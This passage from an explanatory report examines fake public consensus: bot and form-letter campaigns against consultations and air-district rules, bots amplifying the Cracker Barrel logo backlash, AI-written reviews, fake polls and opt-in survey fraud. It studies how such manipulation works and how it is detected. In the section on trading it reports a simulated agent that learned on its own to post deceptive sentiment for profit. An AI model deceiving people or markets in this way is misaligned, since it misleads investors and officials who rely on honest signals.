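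The Guardian called the episode the first known attempt to use AI to derail health policy in Britain. The study refers only to bots and automated responses, as does *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), the announcement from Gilmore's university, the University of Bath. The consultation had 27 boxes where people could explain their views in up to 300 words each, and the bots left them all empty. ChatGPT had been available for almost a year and could have filled them for little money, so the operator either didn't have an LLM or didn't see the need for one, since a simple script can tick three boxes 90,000 times.

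Nobody has established who was behind the bots. Maani and Gilmore say they can't attribute them to anybody, but they think the scale and consistency of the activity suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to the tobacco industry's history of organising mass responses to consultations. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

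Some of the government's own figures fit the tobacco explanation badly. The form required everyone to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and of those who declared a link and answered the question, 64% wanted restrictions on disposable vapes. That doesn't rule out a tobacco company, since someone behind a covert campaign would hardly declare their links on the form. But the bots also ignored the tobacco proposals, which a cigarette company would probably care about more. A maker or seller of disposables seems at least as plausible a source, as does one angry person who could program.

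The bots did not stop the policy. Britain banned the sale of disposable vapes in June 2025, and the wider Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026. The department told the Guardian that its controls "worked effectively in this case", which is fair. Maani worries that nobody would know about a campaign the controls missed.

### What is known about the South Coast emails

CiviClick, the company that sent the emails about gas heaters in southern California, advertises its use of AI. The South Coast case has therefore become the standard example of AI astroturfing, although the evidence supports a narrower claim.

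The proposed rules were less drastic than much of the opposition suggested. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that they would not have banned gas heaters. They would have set manufacturers targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The air district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

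Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, so 20,000 emails were bound to stand out. Some were odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address.

These oddities show that software sent the emails in bulk and that nobody checked them carefully. They don't show that an LLM wrote them, because an ordinary mail-merge program, which inserts names into a template, could make the same mistakes. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company had not used AI for this client. Planning Magazine reports that the district never concluded that the comments were AI-generated. A press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that supported the rules, nevertheless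 refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments". CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* reprints the release.

Clevinger also told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 of them sent a message, which seems possible for people who have supported campaigns before. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had informed residents about costly rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. By their account, the emails were genuine complaints that a campaign had prompted, much like form letters.

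The main evidence against that account is the district's own check, in which three of the five people who answered said they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names.

### What five answers can establish

Three forgeries among five senders do not justify an estimate of 12,000 forgeries (60%) among all 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 unauthorised emails.

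They were probably not a random sample, because people decided for themselves whether to answer, and 167 of the 172 whom staff contacted didn't. The range of possibilities is therefore wider still:

- If everyone who stayed silent had really sent an email, only 3 of the 172 emails were unauthorised, or 1.7%. Across the whole campaign, that would be about 350.
- If nobody who stayed silent had sent one, 170 of the 172 were unauthorised, or 99%. That would be about 19,800.

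The replies could overstate or understate the problem. They may overstate it because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to answer than someone who sent an email and forgot about it. A person who clicked a button months earlier may also not recognise a letter that the platform worded for them. But the replies may miss some fake messages, because people who don't exist can't answer.

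If only 1% of the emails were unauthorised, a random group of 172 would still contain three or more of them about a quarter of the time. If people whose names the campaign had misused were also the keenest to complain, the district could easily have received the answers it did. The check shows that forgery happened, and that Klink's description can't be true of every email, if the three people remembered correctly, but it doesn't show that forgery was common.

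If all 172 randomly chosen senders had answered, the results would have given the true percentage to within seven or eight points. But it was hard to get people to reply. An unexpected email from a government cybersecurity team, asking whether you really sent a message last spring, looks a lot like a scam.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

The rules failed by seven votes to five and would have passed if two members had changed sides. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times, in the report that Government Technology republished, that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink went further in a sponsored article, saying that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". He had reason to exaggerate, since consultants win clients by taking credit for victories. The campaign's opponents also have a reason to agree with him, because a vote decided by forged emails would be easier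 to challenge than one decided by concerns about the cost of heat pumps.

The board was under plenty of other pressure:

- Klink says that almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups and a candidate for governor opposed the rules. Takemura reports that the gas utility SoCalGas and its allies encouraged mayors to object and spread misleading information. The mayors themselves were real.
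- In the weeks before the vote, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.
- A federal appeals court had already struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- About 250 people took part in the board's meeting, in person or online. Many of the opponents were worried about the cost of upgrading their homes.

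Any of these could have changed two votes. The emails may also have reinforced them. A board member who heard from forty councils might have suspected lobbying, and 20,000 emails from residents would have made the councils look representative. In that case the emails helped, but one can't say how much of the decision was due to them.

The link to the gas industry is also weaker than some accounts imply. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of SoCalGas. But the firm has more than 100 clients, and Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign. After the vote, the board sent the proposals back to a committee, so the rules are delayed but could still be adopted.

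### Letters that residents denied writing

A smaller case in the San Francisco area offers better evidence of forgery. In 2025, board members of the Bay Area Air District received emails opposing rules that would phase out sales of gas water heaters. The Common Sense Coalition sent the emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. The coalition is linked to the Bay Area Council, a business group. The Sierra Club (2026) notes that the council's members include Chevron and Phillips 66.

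For *'This was forged'*, San Francisco Chronicle reporters contacted people named on 85 emails released through a public records request. Anthony Clewis, of San Pablo, told them he had never written the letter sent in his name. The Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails, about 12%, were unauthorised.

That is a minimum based on ten people, while the South Coast figure is based on three. The Bay Area campaign was also much smaller, and its 85 emails were too few to overwhelm anyone. They might still have mattered, because a board member may read 85 emails individually and remember a few, but would see 20,000 only as a total. As with the South Coast campaign, nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails, and copying a name and address into a form doesn't require AI.

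It is unclear whether the letters had any effect. Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement by a climate campaign group, praised the board in May 2026 for moving forward with the rules. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that by October, officials were recommending a delay and the coalition had claimed victory. The rules would eventually affect 2.8 million homes, so the district had practical reasons to hesitate. The Chronicle's findings had also been public for months by then, and officials who knew that some letters were forged were less likely to rely on them.

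CiviClick has faced a similar complaint in North Carolina, where its platform sent county commissioners emails in support of a gas pipeline. Two commissioners wrote back, believing the emails came from constituents. The people who answered said they had sent nothing and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. The commissioners discovered the problem only because they replied to the emails.

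In spring 2026, 22 state and local officials in California asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns. Prosecutors can demand a platform's records, which might show when each supposed sender clicked a button and what they saw. Such records would be far better evidence of whether people consented than another round of emails to residents.

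### Templates and disputed totals

In July 2026, a US federal consultation about a gun form received 2,072 supportive comments that fitted a single template. This is good evidence that the comments had a common source, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether they came from real supporters. Thousands of gun owners could have filled in the template on a campaign's website, or one person could have filled it in using a list of names. The template is also weak evidence of AI use. If anything, it suggests that the organiser didn't use an LLM to vary the wording, though they could have used one to fill in the gaps.

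In the other case, a docket on a rule about federal grants, analysts dispute even the number of comments, which one count puts at nearly 500,000. A petition with 10,000 signatures may be recorded as one comment or as 10,000. Agencies that receive many copies of the same letter sometimes publish only one, so the number of comments received can be much larger than the number available online. Two different totals may therefore both be correct. Analysts need to agree on what to count before they can usefully estimate what proportion was fake.

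### Does the number of comments matter?

Under US federal law, the number of comments for or against a proposed rule mostly doesn't matter. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to let interested people comment and to consider the relevant material they submit. The Supreme Court, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), described the duty as considering and responding to significant comments. A comment is significant because of its content, such as a cost the agency overlooked or a flaw in its data. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the idea that the side with more comments should win.

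The net neutrality repeal illustrates the rule. When the same court reviewed it in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), it upheld most of the repeal without considering which side had sent more comments. But a few detailed objections from Santa Clara County, its firefighters and others had more legal force than the 18 million fake comments. The court sent part of the decision back because the FCC had not dealt properly with their concerns about public safety.

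This gives an operator who wants to influence a federal rule little reason to rely on sheer volume, and it might make LLMs more useful than scripts. An agency can answer 100,000 identical letters with one paragraph. If an LLM produced 500 letters that each raised a different technical point, the agency would have to work out which points were significant and answer those, or risk losing in court. The letters could delay a rule even if everyone suspected their origin, because a point's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. None of the cases above seems to have involved this tactic.

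Such legal rules do not stop elected officials from caring about numbers. The South Coast board includes elected politicians, whose job is partly to know what residents want, and they could reasonably give some weight to 20,000 residents who really objected to a fee. But treating the emails as a poll would be a mistake. The district has more than 17 million residents, so even if every email had been genuine, only about one resident in 850 would have written. The number seemed large because the board usually hears from almost nobody. That low participation makes local bodies easy targets, as Weiss's thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan showed.

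The British government published percentages for every question in its consultation on vaping and cited "widespread support" as a reason to regulate vapes without nicotine. But it decided to seek the power to restrict the flavours of those vapes even though 47.2% of respondents opposed extending flavour restrictions to them and only 40.9% were in favour. When it set policy, it also disregarded the views of people with declared links to the tobacco industry, however many there were. The consultation informed the government's decisions but did not bind it, so an undetected flood of bots might not have prevented the ban on disposable vapes, though it would have made the ban much harder to defend.

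The valid responses left after removing the bots still weren't representative of the public. People aged 45 to 54 made up 24% of the individuals who responded but only 13% of the population, and people over 75 hardly took part. The 79.6% therefore describes people who cared enough to fill in a long form.

Newspapers and campaigners also count submissions, because a number fits in a headline more easily than a technical argument. Klink thought the volume mattered because the district's staff were "not used to getting tens of thousands of emails". Reporters who later exposed the campaign also led with the 20,000 figure. A false total can therefore matter politically even when officials are legally required to ignore it, because they have to explain their decisions to people who have seen it.

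### Which cases involved AI, and which changed a decision?

| Case | How the messages came about | Did AI write them? | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Fabricated sign-ups and a student's script | No sign of it | Probably none, beyond political cover |
| Weiss's Medicaid experiment, 2019 | GPT-2 and a bot | Yes | None, because Weiss withdrew them |
| Kreps and Kriner's experiment, 2020 | GPT-3 and students | Yes, in part | Legislators replied, but the experiment did not measure votes |
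| British vaping consultation, 2023 | Bots ticking boxes | No text to write | None, because officials removed them |
| South Coast emails, 2025 | Bulk emails through CiviClick, some apparently without consent | Unproven, and the company denies it | Possible, alongside other pressures |
| Bay Area emails, 2025 | Emails through Speak4, at least ten without consent | Unproven | Unclear |
| Gun form, 2026 | One template | Unproven | Unknown |
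| Grant rule, 2026 | Disputed | Unproven | Unknown |

There is so far no established case in which officials decided differently because AI had been used to fake public demand. The two experiments are the only cases in which an LLM certainly wrote the messages, and both used models that are now very old. False messages may well have changed a decision only in the South Coast case, where it is unclear whether AI was used.

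This should not be very reassuring. Officials caught the vaping bots because they were crude, and the Bay Area forgeries were discovered because the emails used the names of real people, whom a reporter could call. An operator with a current LLM could avoid both problems by sending a small council 300 different letters from invented residents. If such a campaign had already worked, it would probably look like an ordinary consultation with an unusually high number of responses.

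## Can AI systems fake the demands of customers and investors?

Bots have made customers' anger look bigger than it was, and readers can't reliably tell AI-written reviews from genuine ones. There is much weaker evidence that AI agents have invented a customer or investor demand and made a company act on it.

Companies generally don't have to consult the public about their menus or logos, but their managers watch what people write because unpopularity costs money. Fake demand can therefore sway managers directly. It can also mislead buyers, who choose products partly by other people's ratings, and investors and bank customers, who may sell shares or withdraw savings because others seem to be doing so.

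### The Cracker Barrel logo

The best-known case of pressure on managers involves Cracker Barrel, an American chain of about 660 country-style restaurants. Its new logo dropped the man in overalls leaning on a barrel and showed only the company's name.

- **18 August 2025:** The company revealed the new logo in the fourth paragraph of a press release about its autumn menu, as Durbin (2025) recounts in *Cracker Barrel’s inconvenient fact*.
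- **19–21 August:** Accounts on X with large followings, run by people, called the change "woke". Automated accounts then repeated the message, according to PeakMetrics, a firm that analyses online narratives.
- **21 August:** The company lost nearly $100 million in market value, as Lake (2025) reported in *Cracker Barrel’s first rebrand in nearly 50 years backfired*.
- **25 August:** The company said it "could have done a better job" of explaining itself, Fortune (2025) reported, but it kept the new logo.
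- **26 August:** President Trump told the company in the morning to bring back the old logo. It did so that evening.
- **27 August:** The shares rose 8% and closed above their price from before the announcement.
- **17 September:** Managers told investors that restaurant visits, which had been down 1% in early August, had since been down 8%. Durbin (2025), in *Cracker Barrel sees lower sales, weaker customer traffic ahead in coming year*, adds that they had also paused the remodelling of the restaurants.
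- **July 2026:** The company announced that its chief executive, Julie Masino, would leave.

### How much of the backlash came from bots?

PeakMetrics examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and flagged 44.5% as probably automated, including 49% of those calling for a boycott. Consultants working for Cracker Barrel reportedly estimated 32–37%. Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis* classified 21% of the profiles in the discussion as fake.

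These figures don't necessarily contradict one another, because the analysts counted different things. A few bots that post often can account for a large share of posts but a small share of profiles. PeakMetrics found that some accounts had posted the same boycott message 10 to 20 times each.

The share of flagged posts also depends on the period measured. Between 19 August and 5 September, X carried about two million posts on the subject, and PeakMetrics flagged 24% of them. That is within the 20–30% range usual in online controversies, so bots were unusually active on the first day but not over the whole dispute.

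Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* puts the number of boycott posts at about 1,000, so the 49% figure covers only roughly 490 posts. PeakMetrics also reports that 70% of boycott posts used identical phrasing, which it treats as a sign of automation, although real people copy slogans too. If both percentages describe the same posts, at least 200 of the identical ones came from accounts that PeakMetrics had not flagged.

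PeakMetrics concludes that bots didn't start the dissatisfaction but "manufactured its scale", which seems too strong. Without the flagged posts, the first-day sample would still have contained about 29,000 posts, and the whole dispute would still have produced about 1.5 million. Bots may have prompted some of those human posts by pushing the subject up people's feeds, but the analysis doesn't measure how many.

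PeakMetrics calls the bots "AI-driven", but its published evidence doesn't establish what AI contributed. That evidence is repetition and identical wording, which simple scripts also produce.

Both firms sell tools for monitoring online conversations, and in their reports both advise companies to look out for the kind of manipulation they claim to have found. This gives them a commercial reason to present an ordinary quarrel as an attack, and outsiders can't check which accounts they flagged. Their counts could still be right, and detection firms have data that few others collect.

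### Would the company have kept the logo without them?

Cyabra's main argument is that the shares fell 10.5% between 20 and 22 August, when fake profiles were most active. But real users, newspapers and politicians were also discussing the logo then, so we would expect the fake posts and the price fall to coincide even if investors were reacting only to the genuine discussion. Cyabra counted 3,268 times that genuine profiles engaged directly with the fake ones, a small number for a discussion of two million posts. Its figure of nearly 4.5 million "potential views" doesn't measure how many people saw the fake posts.

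Much of the anger was real. Durbin (2026), in *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down a year after logo debacle*, quotes a customer in a Mississippi branch who wanted the restaurant to stay as it was. The fall in visits is stronger evidence, because only real customers can stop visiting a restaurant. They kept staying away after the old logo returned. Durbin reports that sales at existing restaurants fell 5% in the autumn and 7% in the quarter that ended in January, before the decline eased to 2.6% in the spring.

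The bots may have contributed to the fall in visits by helping to amplify a row about wokeness that put some customers off. Other customers disliked the remodelled restaurants. Visits were also already 16% below their 2019 level before Masino's changes, although sales had begun to recover.

Counting bots also can't show whether the real people posting were customers. Trump urged Cracker Barrel to admit a mistake "based on customer response (the ultimate Poll)". Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) quotes the company's withdrawal statement, which thanked "our guests" for sharing their voices. But nobody had checked how many of the people posting were guests. The accounts that began the campaign had a history of political quarrels, and posts by real people who never eat at Cracker Barrel are, like posts by bots, poor evidence of what its customers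 want.

Nobody has shown what the company would have done without the bots. X's own records might help by showing how many real users first saw the subject through a flagged account. The public evidence suggests that bots enlarged the backlash on its first day, but the company might well have retreated anyway, with its shares falling, its regular customers complaining and the president joining in.

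### Reviews by customers who don't exist

Fake customer reviews try to sway other customers' individual purchases. A shopper usually sees an average rating, the number of reviews and the text of a few. LLMs add little to the first two, since a script can already submit five-star ratings, but they can write any number of plausible reviews to accompany those ratings.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. LLMs did no better, and some did worse. People were too suspicious of praise and too ready to believe fake complaints, whereas the LLMs tended to accept most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

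It is harder to tell how many published reviews AI has written. British government research from 2023, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake, but that includes reviews by paid humans. The Transparency Company, which sells detection software, reported in late 2024 that it had examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and was confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million of them, or about 3%. Some of those may be honest, since a satisfied patient can ask a chatbot for help with the wording.

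Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, avoided the problem of identifying individual AI-written texts. They took more than 13 million reviews of businesses on Trustpilot from 2023 and 2024, and asked what changed when OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. The method has three steps:

1. Compare the seven days before each release or price cut with the seven days after it.
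2. Do so separately for verified reviews, which Trustpilot has linked to a real transaction, and for unverified ones, which are easier to fake.
3. Subtract the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones. Anything that affects both kinds, such as a bad week for deliveries, should cancel out.

After these events, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to the average verified rating. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for more of the effect than price cuts did.

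Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. Such sabotage is older than LLMs. In 2014, Dover helped show that hotels with certain kinds of competitor next door received more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, than on Expedia, where only paying guests could. Attacking competitors this way would also be a shrewd tactic if readers believe complaints as readily as Meng and colleagues found.

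But other explanations fit the numbers. Trustpilot says it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that its filters may catch false praise more often than false complaints. Angry customers may also have used the new models to write honest complaints. The researchers had expected AI-written text to be more uniform, but they found no significant change in the reviews' length or similarity to one another. The study is good evidence that something changed when models improved, but it doesn't show what share of reviews was fake or AI-written.

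### What false reviews do to sales

The best evidence on how fake reviews affect sales comes from reviews written by people rather than AI. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and tracked their products, whose ratings rose briefly. A temporary crackdown by Amazon let the researchers separate the effect of the reviews from that of advertising and other changes, and they concluded that the fake reviews had a large effect on sales. When sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and one-star reviews increased, especially for new products, apparently because many buyers were disappointed.

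The shift on Trustpilot looks tiny by comparison. Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2016) estimated that an extra star on Yelp raises a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%. If the same held on Trustpilot, a fall of 0.017 stars would cost the average business only about 0.1% of its revenue. But if the extra one-star reviews were all for a few small firms, those firms could lose much more.

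### From posts to prices

False social media posts can affect share prices without persuading any human investor, because some trading programs score posts as positive or negative and buy or sell on the result. Their trades move the price, journalists report the move, and the report gives people something new to post about. Part of this happened in the Cracker Barrel dispute, when the $100 million loss made headlines.

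Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a small version of this system using real Nasdaq orders replayed through a simulated exchange. One program, the learner, chose how many shares to trade and what mood to express about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. An LLM turned that mood into a post. About once a minute, a second program read a sample of the posts and traded based on their mood.

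The learner's only reward was the change in the value of its holdings. It learned to raise its profit by slanting its posts, though nobody told it to mislead anyone. When it couldn't post, it was not an especially good trader, and it lost money on average in five of nine stocks during hours it hadn't trained on.

The second program's rule shows why controlling many accounts would be useful. The program labelled every post positive, neutral or negative, gave each label a confidence between 0 and 1, added up the confidences for each label and followed the one with the highest total. Suppose six real investors each write a negative post that scores 0.9, for a total of 5.4. If one operator uses seven accounts to write positive posts that score 0.8 each, those posts total 5.6 and the program buys. It has no way to detect that the seven accounts have the same owner.

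Byrd built that trader to be open to manipulation because the experiment required it. Professional firms presumably use better filters and more kinds of data. The learner also posted alone, so the simulation shows that a program can discover deceptive posting for itself, but it doesn't show that a swarm could move Apple's share price.

Markets have reacted to false posts, at least briefly. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% before recovering within minutes. The image faked an event rather than widespread opinion, although repetition by many accounts helped make it look true.

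Operators can also fake the trades themselves. In 2025, the cryptocurrency firm Gotbit pleaded guilty in an American court to a scheme in which its software traded tokens between accounts the firm controlled. Buyers mistook this activity for real demand. The scheme was in effect a Sybil attack on a market, and it required only ordinary automation.

### Can a rumour start a bank run?

Banks are unusually vulnerable to false beliefs about what their customers are doing. A bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods, so it can't repay everyone at once. If a customer expects others to withdraw their money, it makes sense to withdraw first, even if the bank is sound. An AI system posing as many worried depositors could therefore start a real bank run.

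Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours. Tweets using the bank's stock symbol jumped at about nine o'clock on the morning of 9 March, and tweets using its name followed about two and a half hours later (Cookson and Schiller, 2023, *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*). The order suggests that investors raised the alarm and depositors then discussed it.

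In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter made things worse for other banks. They measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the crisis, so that the panic couldn't affect the measure. In the August 2025 revision, banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run. Exposure did the most damage to banks that were already vulnerable, and it also predicted larger deposit withdrawals.

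In their June 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues reported that negative tweets were followed by immediate share losses. The revised paper finds that attention amplified the risk of a run, particularly when people retweeted widely, but a negative tone did not. If that is right, an operator would gain more from making many accounts talk about the bank at once, which bots are good at, than from posting frightening messages.

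None of this makes the run a synthetic consensus. The bank had large losses on its bonds, more than 90% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, and its customers were real people who knew one another. The 2023 draft mentions clear examples of misinformation, but the study measures how social media amplified a panic and doesn't test whether somebody could create one.

In a British survey from February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed people AI-made content suggesting that their money was unsafe. Of 500 respondents, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to (Tech Monitor). The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift as much as £1 million of deposits. They based this on average bank balances, the price of adverts and the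 number of people likely to see them (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

That estimate is hard to believe. The study used an average balance of £8,267, so moving £1 million would take about 121 people emptying their accounts, at a cost of 8p each. Businesses would pay far more than that to persuade someone to switch banks. People in a survey read the material because a researcher asked them to, whereas most people scroll past an advert. It is also easier to say you would move your money than to move it. At the time, Britain guaranteed deposits of up to £85,000 per person at each bank, so most of these customers had little reason to withdraw their money.

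In May 2019, however, false WhatsApp messages about Britain's Metro Bank led some customers to queue at branches for the contents of their safe-deposit boxes, though the bank survived. This is better evidence than the survey that a rumour can change behaviour, but it suggests a much smaller effect than £1 million for every £10.

### Shareholders are harder to invent

There seems to be no documented case of a campaign that invented shareholders to pressure a company's board. Companies have an advantage over councils because votes belong to shares and brokers record who owns them, so an operator who poses as a thousand angry investors on a forum still can't vote as them.

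Cracker Barrel illustrates the difference. Cyabra found fake profiles attacking Masino as a failed leader, but many real users also wanted her gone. Steak n' Shake, a rival chain, publicly called for her dismissal. Its owner, Biglari Holdings, was a Cracker Barrel shareholder and had opposed the company's management for years. By 6 November, Cracker Barrel's shares were down about 32% for the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Stock Tumbles and CEO Is in Hot Seat* (2025). Shareholders voted later that month, and Masino kept her job until the following summer.

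The register of shareholders prevents the operator of a false crowd from inventing voters, but the crowd could still influence a shareholder vote by persuading real investors that customers had lost trust in the chief executive.

### Why a short deception can pay

A consultation takes weeks or months, and officials can remove false responses before they decide, as they did in the British vaping consultation. But market prices move within minutes, and a completed trade usually stands even if everyone learns the next day that the news behind it was false.

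Short sellers borrow shares they expect to fall, sell them and buy them back more cheaply. A trader who did this with $1 million of Cracker Barrel shares just before the 10.5% fall, and bought them back at the bottom, would have made about $105,000 before costs. Exposing the bots in September would not have undone the profit. There is no sign that anyone did this, and PeakMetrics blamed political activists. But the example shows how a campaign could pay for itself without changing the company's decision about the logo.

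The profit is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In 2013, the Scottish trader James Craig opened Twitter accounts imitating two well-known research firms and used them to post false allegations about two American companies. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, one company's shares fell 28% before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading, and the other's fell 16%. Craig traded both stocks but made almost nothing, because the prices recovered quickly and he bought and sold at the wrong moments.

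Markets also have defences that public consultations lack. Anyone who spots a false price can make money by trading against it, but nobody earns anything by correcting a false total in a consultation. The manipulator also has to trade through an account, which usually gives investigators a name to look for. A campaigner who only wants a rule dropped or a logo restored never has to collect any money, so there is no trading account for investigators to trace.

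## How does a false consensus spread between media, polls, search and AI systems?

A claim about public opinion can gain credibility by moving from one channel to another. Suppose an operator uses 200 accounts to complain about a town's new parking charges. The platform lists the subject as trending, and a local reporter writes that residents are angry. A councillor mentions the article at a meeting. The operator then uses the accounts to post a clip of the councillor as proof that the town opposes the charges.

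Only the operator has to lie. Everyone else relies on the step before and skips a check that would have exposed the fraud.

| Step | What the claim seems to gain | The check that nobody makes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts become a trend | Popularity | Whether the accounts belong to different people |
| A reporter writes that residents are angry | A journalist's judgement | Whether the people quoted exist and live in the town |
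| A councillor cites the article | Official recognition | Whether the reporter had any source besides the posts |
| The accounts post the councillor's words | Outside confirmation | Whether the councillor knew anything that the accounts hadn't supplied |

This is called circular reporting. It is hard to notice because the reporter and the councillor are independent of the operator, even though everything they know about the town's anger comes from the same 200 accounts. A reader who treats the trend, the article and the councillor as three pieces of evidence is counting one operator three times.

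False support can also attract real support. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) cites a Vulture report that marketers pay networks of accounts to post about songs, films and celebrities until recommendation algorithms pick up the subject and real people join in. A reporter who checks at that stage will find real fans, just as reporters covering the Cracker Barrel logo could find customers who were really annoyed. Finding real supporters doesn't show how the support started or how large it would have been without the fake support.

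### An invented poll

In August 2026, a fake opinion poll went through most of these steps within days. Median Strategies, a polling firm with no track record, posted figures that put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) describe what happened next in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*. Social media accounts that collect polls passed the figures on, Bass's campaign shared them as evidence that it was "gaining momentum", and the California Post covered them. On the betting site Kalshi, the price of a contract that pays out if Bass wins rose from about 63 cents to about 65 within fifteen minutes of Median's post.

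After a Los Angeles Times reporter began asking questions, Median admitted that it had made up this poll and two others. Bass's campaign deleted its post but defended itself by saying that the poll "was reported on by multiple news outlets". AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' professional association, mentions at least one outlet that reported it. The campaign was using press coverage as proof of the poll, which is the last step in the table.

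The person behind Median was Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate who wanted to see whether fake polls could spread, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. Berkemeyer reports in *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats* that Prakash used AI, though inventing poll numbers doesn't require it.

The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne did check Median. They asked it for basic information, such as who ran the firm, got no answer and left its polls out of their databases. An LLM could easily write plausible replies to such questions, and Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne admitted that Median's polls might have been included if it had sent some.

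The poll probably had little effect on opinion. A two-cent change means little in a market where the typical trade had been under $10. Another of Median's polls put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other polls had also shown Hong ahead by double digits. Those polls were wrong too, but their agreement with the fake made it believable. Axios presents the fake as reinforcing a belief that Hong was the clear favourite, but Peoples and colleagues found that Median's Wisconsin post drew little reaction.

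### Young churchgoers who may not have existed

A poll that chooses people at random should be a good defence against fake accounts, because running a thousand accounts on X doesn't make anyone more likely to be chosen. But many online polls are "opt-in", which means that people sign up to take part, usually for a reward, so somebody with fifty accounts can sign up fifty times.

In April 2025, the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on an opt-in survey by the polling company YouGov. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the survey suggested that the share of people in England and Wales who went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%. Among people aged 18 to 24, it had supposedly risen from 4% to 16%. The findings made headlines for months. About a year later, the society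 withdrew the report because YouGov had found fraudulent responses in the data and admitted failing to switch on some of its quality controls.

The Bible Society had asked YouGov about the data several times, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). This was reasonable, but it meant asking the original source to confirm its own data. Outside experts had warned for most of the year that the figures clashed with other research. David Voas, a specialist in the study of religion, said that the society had not let other researchers examine the data. NatCen's *No revival in sight* puts church attendance in Britain below its pre-pandemic level. The society still believes that interest in Christianity is growing and points to rising Bible sales. Those sales are at least evidence from a separate source, but they don't measure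 church attendance.

Nobody has shown that AI wrote the answers or that anyone wanted to fake a revival. The more likely motive was YouGov's rewards. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains that people who cheat on surveys tend to answer "yes" to everything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, adds that in the United States they often claim to be under 30. Someone who claims to be 22 and says yes to every question will look like a young churchgoer. If British cheats behave the same way, they could have produced much of the apparent revival by accident.

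Trap questions catch careless cheats fairly easily. In Mercer's survey of 11,114 Americans, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions. An AI agent is less likely to say yes to them.

### An AI agent that answers surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to find out whether survey companies would notice one. It works as follows:

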